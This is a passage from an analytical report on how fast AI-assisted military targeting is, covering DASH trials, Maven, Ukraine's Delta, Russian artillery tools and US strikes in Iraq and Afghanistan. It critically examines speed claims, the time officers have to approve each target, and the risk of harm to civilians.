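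The official account rates the software's accuracy as on par with people's. In one case it mentions, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and it projects that a single adjustment "would have raised" the share to more than 90%. Claude was more cautious, saying the options "weren't necessarily completely viable." In his example, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor although cloud and bad weather would interfere with it. An experienced officer would probably notice this, but would have to check the weather as well as the proposal, and the eight seconds do not include the time for that.

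Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution to a problem would need 50 minutes, about three times as long as the crews took to come up with options themselves. The software would have to show the officer a short list, so the quality of its ranking matters as much as that of its best option.

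DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. The broader task was to write courses of action, or multi-step plans, for problems such as an airstrike or a damaged air base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans.

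This is the strongest published result for AI in any of these trials, since the software was both faster and better. But the comparison is between the best tool's 97% and the 48% that people typically achieved. The Air Force did not give the other tools' scores, which would show how much depends on choosing the right product.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the conditions also favored the machines. The organizers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. People and software received the same roughly 20 pages of background, which the people often forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data and rewritten the material so that its software could use it. Reports that arrive during a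 battle will not have been prepared this way. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a unit can carry out.

The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused the mistake in Claude's example from DASH 2. Staff introduced it by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed that kind of mistake. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people still had work to do after the first minute.

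The latest DASH experiment ended in September 2026. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload, but gives no new figures for speed or errors.

### How much time an approver has

None of these trials published the time that an officer spent on each approval. An upper limit follows from the number of officers and the number of targets:

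review time per target in minutes = approvers × 60 ÷ targets per hour

The formula assumes that each target needs one approver, that the work is evenly shared, and that nobody takes a break or does anything else. If a commander and a legal adviser both have to examine every target, each role needs its own calculation, and the smaller group limits the overall rate.

| Approvers | At 15 targets an hour | At 1,000 targets an hour |
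| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 min | 3.6 s |
| 3 | 12 min | 10.8 s |
| 10 | 40 min | 36 s |
| 20 | 80 min | 72 s |

At fifteen targets an hour, a single approver has four minutes for each target. Two approvers sharing the work have eight, more than the five minutes of judgment in the invented manual mission above, so this rate need not rush anyone. But extra approvers help only if the target can wait. If each mission has to be finished within four minutes, as Ellis's figure may imply, adding officers cannot make time for a 12-minute review.

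The second column comes from an aim that Army leaders set for Maven. According to Probasco, they want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets." The 1,000 decisions include rejected targets, though the figure is often taken to mean 1,000 strikes. It is also unclear how many people would approve targets. Probasco refers to firing units in the plural, while a version quoted by Army Times has the system and soldiers helping "a commander" process the 1,000 decisions. One commander would have 3.6 seconds per decision, enough to read a label and press a button. A single approver handling 15 targets an hour has four minutes for each, and the Army would need 67 approvers to give 1,000 targets an hour the same attention.

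Quick rejections would free time for the rest. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are obviously unsuitable and take two seconds each to reject. One approver then has 18 seconds for each of the remaining 100, and five approvers have 2 minutes 42 seconds. Whether this is acceptable depends on how obvious the rejections are and on what the software has already filtered out without showing anyone.

It also depends on how often the software is wrong. Murray said in 2021 that experimental algorithms could reach about 98.8% accuracy in recognizing military equipment. At that rate, about 12 of 1,000 identifications would be wrong, compared with 400 at the 60% accuracy that Tech Brew reports for Maven. Analysts may catch many of these mistakes before the targets reach an approver, so neither figure is the error rate for the targets an approver sees. But an approver who has only a few seconds per target has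 little chance of catching the remaining mistakes.

Maven's reported workload is already well above 15 an hour. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Over 24 hours, 5,000 targets is 208 an hour, which would give one reviewer 17 seconds for each. Processing a target is not the same as approving a strike on it. Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had flagged the targets. The formula gives the most time an officer could spend, and he or she may well spend less.

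### What a training range leaves out

In live-fire exercises, the soldiers usually know what the targets are. An inflatable tank in an open field and a wreck in an impact area are lawful to destroy, and nobody lives beside them. If the software labels the wrong wreck as a tank, the unit only wastes a shell, so the approving officer has less reason to hesitate than one looking at a truck on a village street. Ivy Mass and Capstone 6 were more realistic because the opposing force moved and fought back, but their published results do not include wrongly identified targets or simulated civilian casualties.

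Most of the figures also come from people who want the systems to succeed. The Army has asked for about $4 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2027. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the system's common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop. In its report on Ivy Sting 1, Defence Industry Europe said the new system fired faster and more reliably than the older ones. The sources' interest in the systems does not make the figures false, and Claude, Ellis and Ohlund all volunteered weaknesses in systems they were promoting. But officials choose which numbers to release, and they have released many more best times than averages or failure rates.

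Of these trials, only DASH 2 and DASH 3 have published figures for both the speed and the quality of the software's output. Their evaluators judged whether a plan would work, which doesn't establish that it would be lawful, since a tactically sound plan can still cause excessive civilian harm. At Ivy Sting, according to the U.S. Army, a commander reviewed the targets that the software nominated and decided whether to order a fire mission. The Army does not say how many targets the commander turned down. It could test this kind of review fairly cheaply by placing ambulances, buses and farm machinery among the wrecks, withholding their locations from the approving officers, and recording how long each decision takes and how many of these vehicles the officers approve as targets.

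## Times reported from combat in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Combat is a harder test of fast fire support than any training range, because targets hide, move and shoot back. But hardly anyone at the front records exact times. Most published combat times come from officials, officers or journalists, and the slow "before" times are mostly recollections.

### Five attacks in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for 44 days in the autumn of 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians then controlled. Azerbaijan's drones could watch Armenian positions for long periods. Havlík and colleagues based their estimate of a one-to-two-minute kill chain on only five cases from this war.

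Although the study is about artillery, ground-based rockets and missiles were clearly the main weapons in only one of the five cases, an attack on a column of tanks and infantry vehicles. In another, a radar located a howitzer battery, and a Bayraktar TB2 drone confirmed the position and then hit the battery with its own guided munition. Azerbaijani howitzers supported the attack. A drone that fires its own weapon doesn't have to send a call for fire, so its times are a poor guide to how quickly a separate gun crew can respond.

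The researchers included only cases with video showing the moment of detection or tracking, a clear start to the attack and a confirmed effect. This excluded attacks that missed and targets that drove away in time. Video also can't show when an operator decided to strike, so their split between identifying, deciding and striking must depend heavily on their own knowledge of military procedures. They say they wanted a usable framework for simulations, not laboratory precision. Their range for the whole chain is 45 seconds to three minutes.

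By their definition, the first interval ends when someone has identified the target "as legitimate." Few published combat times include a step so close to a check of distinction between military targets and civilians. But near Papravend on September 30, Azerbaijani forces mistook decoys for Osa air defense launchers and spent precision munitions on them without examining them closely. Havlík and colleagues blame time pressure. Azerbaijan lost only ammunition, but an attacker who has no time to tell a decoy from a launcher may not have time to recognize a civilian truck either.

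The study attributes the speed to continuous drone surveillance, some munitions that combined the sensor and the warhead, Armenian units that behaved predictably and hid poorly, and automated fire direction that sent data straight to the weapons. It does not list machine learning as a cause, and the automated fire direction was software for calculation and networking. On this evidence, an army could complete a kill chain in one to two minutes in 2020 with little or no AI.

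### GIS Arta and the one-minute claim

Ukraine's best-known early artillery program, GIS Arta, matches targets to guns much as a taxi app matches passengers to drivers. According to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, it collects sightings from drones, radars, satellite images and observers with mobile phones. It also takes into account which weapon suits the target, for example mortars for soldiers in the open or artillery for a vehicle. Ordinary programmed rules can do this kind of matching without machine learning.

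Reports put the time at roughly a minute, but they measure different intervals. New America gives 30 to 45 seconds, at best, from acquiring the target to the fire mission. Asia Times gives the same range for the time to fire, compared with a typical 20 minutes to program the coordinates into a gun and shoot. The Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* reports that the time between receiving the enemy's location and starting the attack fell from 20 minutes to one or two. A June 2022 article, *UKRAINE CONFLICT*, reports a drop to under a minute only for "some response times" and warns that the effectiveness of such systems will vary.

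These times probably don't include the shell's flight time at long range. A 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometers, according to *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defense institute.

The starting figure of 20 minutes is just as uncertain. Cooper reports in *….and now something entirely different…* that Kropyva, another Ukrainian artillery app, cut the time to engage an unplanned target to a third. The new time was one minute, so the old one must have been about three. The two apps, made for the same army, therefore have similar final times, but their starting times differ by a factor of almost seven. They may have replaced different procedures, or only one of the reports may have counted the wait for approval.

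According to a commentary posted by Low (2022), which compares GIS Arta's 30 seconds with American practice, U.S. artillery took five minutes from call to trigger pull in the Second World War, 15 in Vietnam and an hour by 2022. The commentary attributes the increase to efforts to avoid hitting friendly troops and to military lawyers who vet missions for collateral damage. The numbers are unsourced and deserve little weight. Still, few who praise the program's speed also mention legal review. If the explanation is even partly right, an army trying to match the 30 seconds would have to decide what to do about those checks.

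### Delta, from three days to two minutes

Delta began as a shared digital map and has become the Ukrainian military's main battle management system. Volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014 created it, according to the New York Times report *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). Their targets had often vanished by the time the coordinates passed through a chain of radio calls. The Insider's *General AI* describes Delta's main modules: Monitor is the map, Vezha collects drone video and analyzes it with AI, Target Hub distributes targets among neighboring units, and Mission Control keeps track of drone crews. In August 2025 the defense minister ordered the armed forces to use Delta at all levels, Janes reports.

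Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defense minister, makes the largest claim for Delta. He told Epstein (2025), in *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*, that detecting a target and relaying the data for a strike could once take as much as 72 hours and now takes around two minutes. That would be 2,160 times faster, but "as much as" suggests that he is comparing a bad case in the past with a common one now.

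The two minutes also end when the data reaches the unit that will attack. Myronenko said a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by live video, then needs at least three minutes to launch and reach its target. A howitzer can fire within a few minutes if its crew has set up. Some long-range drones and missiles need between 30 minutes and several hours of preparation. By his figures, few weapons could strike within two minutes of detection unless they were already in the air.

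In Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026), Ukraine's 8th Corps says that soldiers used to write a target report, pass it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, which sometimes took up to three days. With Target Hub, it says, they can immediately see which units are able to hit the target, and a commander can assign one within minutes. The corps tested the module during two months of combat and is offering to help spread it through the military, so it has an interest in the module's success. Delta had been in wartime use for four years by the time of the announcement in March 2026. If the three-day waits were recent, the shared map alone had not ended them, and much of the gain came from eliminating the written report.

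A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps gave Méheut and Konovalova a more useful figure, because it has a clear start and end. The officer said artillery used to open fire 20 minutes or more after a unit reported an enemy position, and now does so after three to five. This is the closest combat match to the headline claim. The new time, measured from request to shot, is within the range of one to seven minutes, but the old time is only about half of 40–50 minutes. The figure is one officer's account of one battalion, without a count of missions. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, published the same day as their report, presented it as the time for drone strikes across the Ukrainian military, although the officer had been talking about artillery.

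Another widely repeated pair of figures has even less evidence to support it. Army Technology quotes an anonymous observer of the war who put the decision cycle at five minutes at the tactical level, where units are in contact with the enemy, and 30 minutes at the operational level, where higher headquarters direct larger operations. The observer called this a "pretty common standard" among both Ukrainian and Russian forces, but did not say what starts or ends the cycle, or how anyone had measured it. The observer also asked whether Western armies could risk keeping a human in the loop if Russia, North Korea, Iran and China did not.

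### Glaz/Groza and the stalled Russian plan

Russia has also reported large time savings, though its programs are much less unified. For about two decades, its defense ministry worked toward an Automated Command and Control System that would link every sensor, headquarters and weapon. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study from CSIS, a Washington research institute, finds that the ministry produced standards and adopted a domestic operating system but never fully deployed the network at the tactical level. State institutes used to building missiles and other hardware did the work, and they gathered software requirements with paper questionnaires.

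An earlier tactical system reached production by 2018, but in the field its data links were unreliable and it resisted jamming poorly. In August 2025 the defense minister announced another system, Svod, with field trials due that autumn. CSIS could not establish whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of earlier projects.

Meanwhile troops adopted smaller tools, often from volunteers and civilian engineers. The most important for artillery is Glaz/Groza, which appeared in 2023 and was in fairly wide use by August 2025. A drone operator puts a crosshair on the target and marks it with one click. Glaz, the program on the operator's controller, works out the coordinates from the drone's position data and sends them to a tablet or laptop running Groza. Groza calculates the range, direction and elevation from stored firing tables, and an officer sends these to the guns. When the first round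 lands, the operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact, and Groza converts the difference into a correction.

CSIS reports that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Unlike most of the Ukrainian figures, this one includes the shell's flight time. The saving is credible because the crosshair replaces map work and several rounds of voice messages, though every step in the process is geometry, calculation or data transfer. CSIS relied on official Russian sources and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups, many linked to developers and volunteers who support the war, and it does not present a set of timed missions.

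"Hours" is also a slow baseline for Russian artillery. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that in 2014 and 2015 Russian units at Debaltseve and Donetsk Airport routinely completed their kill chains within minutes. They were fighting in a small area that they could saturate with surveillance. In 2022, on a much longer front, some Ukrainian soldiers remembered a delay of close to three hours between detection and shelling. RUSI's commentary also reports a wide range, with Russian targeting cycles of three minutes when everything works and 30 when it does not. Fast cycles were possible before Glaz/Groza, which has probably made them more common.

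### What made the missions faster

All of the faster missions depended on drones. A drone finds the target, supplies its coordinates, keeps it in view while others decide, and shows where the shell fell. In October and November 2025, low cloud and fog around Pokrovsk and nearby towns prevented drone crews from identifying targets they had already detected. According to Havlík and colleagues, kill chains that normally took seconds stretched to tens of minutes or hours. The units presumably had the same software and rules as on clear days, so the delays are a rough indication of how much the drones matter.

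Both sides have drones in great numbers, so drones alone do not fully explain the speed. One Modern War Institute article credits a Ukrainian strike within minutes to the fast combination of collection, analysis and execution rather than to a better sensor or drone. In another Modern War Institute article, James Andreasen, a U.S. Army aviator who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how steps that once had to be done in sequence can now be done at the same time. Once a target is on Delta's map, one crew can keep watching it while an analyst refines the identification and a strike crew checks whether the target is in range.

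Andreasen gives equal weight to authority. He writes that Ukrainian forces give the power to engage to the lowest level able to act, and that the commander responsible for the area can attack without asking a distant headquarters. But military insiders told Euromaidan Press that the army is top-heavy and that its junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. Practice probably differs a good deal between units, which would help explain why some waited days and others minutes.

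Two other examples show how much time an approval step can take. Commercial satellite images used to go through a central review in Kyiv that could delay them for hours or days. Some now go straight to soldiers' devices in as little as 15 minutes. UNITED24 Media, citing the companies and participants involved, reports that this has cut the time to locate and hit a target by up to 90%. On the Russian side, mechanized commanders formed improvised platoons of three mortars that could fire without further clearance, according to RUSI's commentary. That change saved time without any software. Removing a review saves the same amount of time whether or not the review was catching mistakes.

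Machine learning is used mainly in Avengers, the program that searches Vezha's video for vehicles. Ukraine's defense minister said in October 2025 that it achieved 70% accuracy with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). Andreasen instead describes the 70% as the share of visible enemy equipment that the program finds. In that case it misses three vehicles in ten, and the figure does not measure how often it marks something that is not an enemy vehicle. The rate of such false detections matters more to anyone who has to distinguish military from civilian trucks. A person still reviews each detection before it goes on the map.

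The best Ukrainian measurement, the Khartiia officer's drop from 20 minutes to between three and five, starts when a unit reports a position, so faster detection cannot have produced that saving. Nor could it have saved the three days that the 8th Corps lost to written reports. Drones, the shared map and shorter approval chains arrived at about the same time, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects. Even so, together they appear to account for most of the time saved so far. Machine learning has mainly increased the number of targets that people have to consider, and Avengers surely finds vehicles that tired people watching dozens of screens would miss.

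### What Ukraine's defense AI center calls automated

Danylo Tsvok heads A1, the AI center that Ukraine's defense ministry founded in March 2026. He told Hunder, in the Reuters report *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, that AI decision-making would speed up the kill chain even more. The report attributes the acceleration so far to constant surveillance and precise strikes by drones, which pilots still mostly fly.

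In April, Tsvok told the Associated Press that AI can automate "parts of the kill chain" and reduces the time between detection and engagement, Euromaidan Press reports in *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain*. He gave no figures. The automation already in use is fairly narrow. Software detects vehicles in video, and some drones can stay aimed at a target during the last seconds of flight after a person has chosen it. Andreasen writes that experienced pilots often prefer to fly those last seconds themselves because they hit more often that way.

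Other functions are still planned. Tsvok wants a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command, and he expects tightly integrated systems within three to five years. His center has built an assistant called SPECTR that answers commanders' questions using data from Delta. As of August 2026, commanders were about to start testing it for planning attacks. NATO Allied Command Transformation has developed an AI model to help Ukraine understand Russian activity and is still integrating it into Delta.

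Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions. Tsvok told Reuters that people could eventually slow autonomous systems down, and asked how they would keep up with the decisions the systems propose. The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, normally suggests targets for its operator to confirm, but according to The Insider, it selects a target and attacks on its own if it loses the link. Andreasen considers systems that search, select and attack without a person uncommon, but the Hornet's backup mode is a response to jamming, which is common.

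### Misses, jamming and missing records

The time to the first shot excludes what happens after a miss. In the attack that Méheut and Konovalova watched from a command post, three drones were airborne within minutes of a Russian soldier being detected. The first missed, and a duty officer passed the location to two other units so they could try.

According to a pro-Ukrainian source cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, only 43% of FPV drone missions hit anything. About 31% failed because of jamming, and another 10% because the warhead did not detonate. At that rate, a unit needs an average of 2.3 attempts per hit. If each attempt takes five minutes and the target does not move, the average time to a hit is almost 12 minutes. Cold makes things worse, since a drone's battery typically lasts half as long at −20°C.

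Official totals have the same gap. Janes quotes the defense minister as saying that Delta helps destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, but that figure does not show how many attacks failed or hit the wrong thing. The officials and officers who supplied the times for Delta did not publish figures for civilian harm with them, or say how many proposed strikes a commander refused. They may have good security reasons for this during a war. But without such figures, readers cannot tell whether a mission took three minutes because the target was obvious or because nobody checked.

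The reported times also come without any record of legal review. Andreasen writes that Ukrainian commanders still set restrictions and decide who may engage, so some of the checking presumably happens before a target appears. He does not mention a lawyer. Much of the information needed to study how targets are checked may already exist, because an entry in Delta can hold the image, the time, the source and the name of the person who reported the target. If the system also logs approvals, the Ukrainian military could work out how long officers looked at each target before approving an attack. Andreasen recommends that American exercises measure the time from detection to a "correct engagement decision," which would require someone to check afterwards whether the decision was right.

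## How militaries compare this with Iraq and Afghanistan

Officers who want faster strikes often argue that the procedures used in Iraq and Afghanistan would be too slow for a larger war. General Mike Murray made the best-known version of this argument in 2021, at a conference on the law of future war. As a division commander in Afghanistan, he had made life-and-death decisions almost daily at a map board or digital display. With him were his intelligence, operations and fire support officers and the command's lawyer, who always had a say on whether a strike was legal. He warned that in a war of long-range missiles, robot swarms and jamming, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard."

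Breaking Defense reports that neither Murray nor the speakers who followed him had a solution. He expected detailed legal discussions to become rare, but he did not claim that every strike must happen within 30 seconds. His hardest example, a swarm of a hundred or more drones flying in low, was a special case because shooting down a drone kills nobody on board. For attacks on people, Murray still wanted a human in the decision.

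Others have since drawn the same contrast. In the 2025 Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired general David Deptula argued that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful against China. In April 2026, Ezekannagha wrote for the Lieber Institute that American counterfire declined during the counterinsurgency years, when U.S. aircraft controlled the sky. The Army is reviving it because it can no longer count on that control and expects to face large artillery forces.

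Most of the officers who make this comparison in public are American, and an older British view complicates it a little. When NATO tightened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in July 2009, Royal Air Force commanders said the change brought the alliance into line with strict procedures that the British had long followed, according to AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009).

### Why a strike could wait

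Counterinsurgency is war against irregular fighters who live among civilians. The insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had mortars and rockets but little heavy artillery, and they could do little against aircraft at high altitude. A headquarters could therefore spend an hour on a decision without much fear that the enemy would shell it or shoot down the drone watching the target.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warheads on Foreheads* (2008) describes how the staff of the air operations center for both wars used that time. Analysts wore 3-D glasses to measure palm trees and compound walls, which helped them estimate the damage around a target. A lawyer was on the center's floor around the clock. Officers once watched a flatbed truck carrying a gun that was still warm and passengers they took for insurgents. An A-10 attack aircraft destroyed the truck after local people walking nearby had moved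 a safe distance away.

Very senior people often had to approve strikes. Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, recalls that every bomb dropped in the country needed approval from the four-star general in charge of U.S. Central Command. He says the restrictive rules once cost the United States a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, reports that in Iraq a warning of high expected civilian harm could go up to the secretary of defense. In 2015, planners told Deptula that approval for a target could take more than 45 days in Syria, where they could not attack some targets unless they were completely certain that nothing else would be damaged.

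The best-known limits came from General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of NATO's force in Afghanistan in June 2009. A month earlier, American air strikes during a long firefight in Farah province had killed at least 26 civilians. U.S. Central Command found the strikes lawful but recommended tactics that prioritized avoiding civilian casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009).

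McChrystal issued his tactical directive in July. The public part appears in *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The directive covered artillery and mortars as well as aircraft, and allowed their use against residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions," which remain secret. McChrystal explained that the campaign depended on the support of the population and was therefore "different from conventional combat." Commanders could still defend their troops with these weapons if they had no other option. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described the aim as reserving close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun.

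When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he found that subordinate commanders had added their own restrictions. His new directive required his approval for any such additions, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*. Some of the time officers spent waiting for permission to fire may therefore have been due to restrictions the top commander had not set.

### Policy, labor and law

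Deptula's testimony makes the clearest case that policy caused the delay. He says restrictions on planners, not a lack of intelligence or technology, limited decisions early in the Afghan war. He describes missions stalling while they waited for the four-star general's approval, but he gives no typical waiting time.

Vreeland (2019), a former Marine targeting officer, describes a different kind of delay in *Targeting the Islamic State*. In 2016 he spent several months in Iraq on one target, a former army depot with more than a hundred bunkers spread over 45 square kilometers, trying to find out which bunkers the Islamic State was using. A drone circled over a small part of the site at a time while an analyst noted any activity. Vreeland then watched the footage again and pasted still pictures into PowerPoint. He believes that AI could have cut the work to weeks without lowering the standard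 of evidence. He was working for Anduril, which sells such technology, by the time he wrote this, but software should be able to shorten hours of copying and pasting.

AI can do a lot to speed up assembling the evidence for a strike, as Vreeland was doing, but very little to shorten the wait for an answer that Deptula's planners faced. Some units also reorganized. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* reports that a special operations task force in Iraq redesigned its targeting cycle and brought in many more analysts, but could not keep this up in the long run.

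In 2021 Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the U.S. Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Peter Hayden, another military lawyer, wrote that soldiers and the public had come to mistake the restrictive policies of the past two decades for the law itself. They called this confusion a "hangover" and warned that it could cause the Army to lose its next war. The Farah case supports them on one point, since the military tightened its rules after strikes it considered lawful.

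*Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) traces how this view spread through speeches, articles and workshops. Modirzadeh, a professor at Harvard Law School, believes the lawyers are acting in good faith. But their reading of the law would permit significantly more death and destruction than the readings of many other states and the Red Cross. Modirzadeh also thinks legal doctrine works best when the public expects armies to follow it and holds them to account. If that is right, lowering public expectations would leave civilians less protected even if no legal rule changed.

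### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003 comes from Probasco, who interviewed participants in Scarlet Dragon and attended one of the development exercises. The study reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps could "match the performance" of a time-critical targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq that "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members." Probasco does not define performance, which could mean the number of targets, the minutes spent on each, or the share of decisions that were right. Ezekannagha's later version, "the same level of efficiency," is no more precise.

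The figure of 2,000 people probably refers to the whole air operations center, though no source confirms this, and almost certainly not to the cell itself. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account written during the invasion, describes a team of 25. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official tally of the air campaign, counts 1,966 people in the center on March 21, 2003. They ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days, including refueling and transport flights. The corps used five fewer people than the 25-person team.

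That comparison is unfair to Maven because the 25 people relied on the rest of the center. They also relied on earlier work. The military had spent months before the war compiling files on Iraqi threats and targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*. But the corps's 20 people had help too, since at least 21 companies worked on Maven and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. A fair comparison would count the supporting staff in both cases or in neither.

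In 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, the coalition flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, a category limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets. That is about 28 a day. At its reported rate of 15 targets an hour, the 4th Infantry Division would get through that many in less than two hours. However, the 2003 missions were real attacks in a country full of civilians, while the corps matched the cell's performance in exercises.

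A newer claim about Maven also depends on a doubtful baseline. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. But the Air Force's tally for 2003 lists almost 20,000 aim points struck in 30 days, or about 660 a day. One target can have several aim points, but a tenfold gain would require an average of more than six per target. Almost four-fifths of the 2003 aim points were struck in close air support or in zones assigned to aircraft, which probably needed less staff work than planned targets. CSIS may have meant only planned targets, in which case the gain could be real but would apply to a narrower task.

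### Troops under fire got help quickly

Most of the slow cases are planned air strikes on a person, a building or a depot. A call for fire is more like an emergency request from troops under attack, and in both wars those requests got a fast response. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, air support reached troops under fire in an average of 10 minutes in Iraq and 12 in Afghanistan in 2008, down from 15 and 20 a year earlier. These times measure only how long the aircraft took to arrive, and in about 90% of all missions the crews used no force. An officer told Orban that during the 2003 invasion the targeting cell had supported special operations teams within two to three minutes. Those were the cell's best cases, but they fall within the one to seven minutes that armies now credit to AI.

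Fast strikes were also more dangerous for civilians than planned ones. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) counted 35 bombings by American and NATO aircraft that killed 437 Afghan civilians in 2006 and 2007. Only one of these bombings in each year was a planned strike. Nearly all the others were rapid responses, often in support of troops who had come under attack.

For a planned strike, American forces had to positively identify the target and study the "pattern of life" around it to see whether civilians were present. Strikes supporting troops in contact had far fewer checks. One was an estimate of civilian harm by the controller on the ground, who might be under fire. Murray remembers a lawyer always being at the map board in the headquarters he commanded, but many urgent strikes began far from such a headquarters.

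Speed was only part of the problem. Troops often ran into insurgents because they had poor intelligence about the area, so some of these strikes would have been risky even with another ten minutes to think. Human Rights Watch does not divide all strikes into planned and unplanned ones, so its figures can't be used to calculate how often each kind killed civilians.

There is some evidence that restraint reduced harm to civilians. In July 2007, NATO and the United States announced that they would use smaller munitions and delay attacks that might harm civilians. Air strikes killed 49 civilians in the last five months of that year, a much lower rate than before, even though the tonnage of bombs rose. Civilian deaths from air strikes rose again in 2008. Petraeus and a co-author, quoted by the ICRC, report that civilian casualties caused by NATO's force fell by 41% between 2010 and 2012, while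 American losses in ground fighting fell by 22%. Petraeus was defending his own policy, and many other things changed in those years, but there is no sign in these figures that protecting civilians led to more soldiers' deaths overall.

Individual crews could also decide to wait. In 2010 the F-16 pilot Houston Cantwell saw insurgents firing on an American convoy from buildings in an Afghan town. The rules and the law would have allowed him to bomb them, but he and his wingman held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings and the enemy fire did not seem to be hurting anyone. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. A slow, low-flying gunship is unlikely to be available against an enemy with modern air defenses.

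A planned strike could also end in a rush. Another of Vreeland's targets was a house by the Euphrates where he believed the Islamic State stored weapons. Higher headquarters had required a last check for civilians on the road outside. Just before the aircraft began their final approach, four men walked into view and entered the house. They were visible for only a few seconds on a poor video feed, and he could not tell whether they were armed. He judged from the earlier intelligence that the target was still valid, and the aircraft bombed it a few minutes later. Vreeland stands by the decision but admits he does not know for certain who the men were.

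### Kunduz and Kabul

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. U.S. Central Command's investigation blamed human errors, compounded by failures of procedure and equipment. The crew had taken off early to help troops in contact, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. They mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building about 400 meters away. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it. The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody involved in the strike had known that the building was a hospital.

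A computer could have compared the coordinates with the no-strike list in well under a second. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that searches the list, and any other data the user selects, for protected sites within a chosen distance of a target. Such a check might well have saved the hospital if the crew had been unable to fire until someone ran it.

The same check would probably not have helped in Kabul on August 29, 2021, because a family home would not normally be on a no-strike list. Three days earlier, a bomb at the airport had killed 13 American service members. American drones followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because officers believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organization. A drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

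The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said considered this easy to miss at the time. Among other changes, he recommended having someone in the strike cell challenge its assumptions.

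Neither strike went through a review like the 45-day approvals of 2015. The Kunduz crew had rushed off to help troops, and the officers in Kabul thought they were stopping an imminent attack, so the two cases are weak evidence that long reviews fail. The Kabul strike does show that hours of surveillance may not correct a mistaken first impression, because the people watching Ahmadi thought everything he did that day fit the theory they already had.

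### The next war and its civilians

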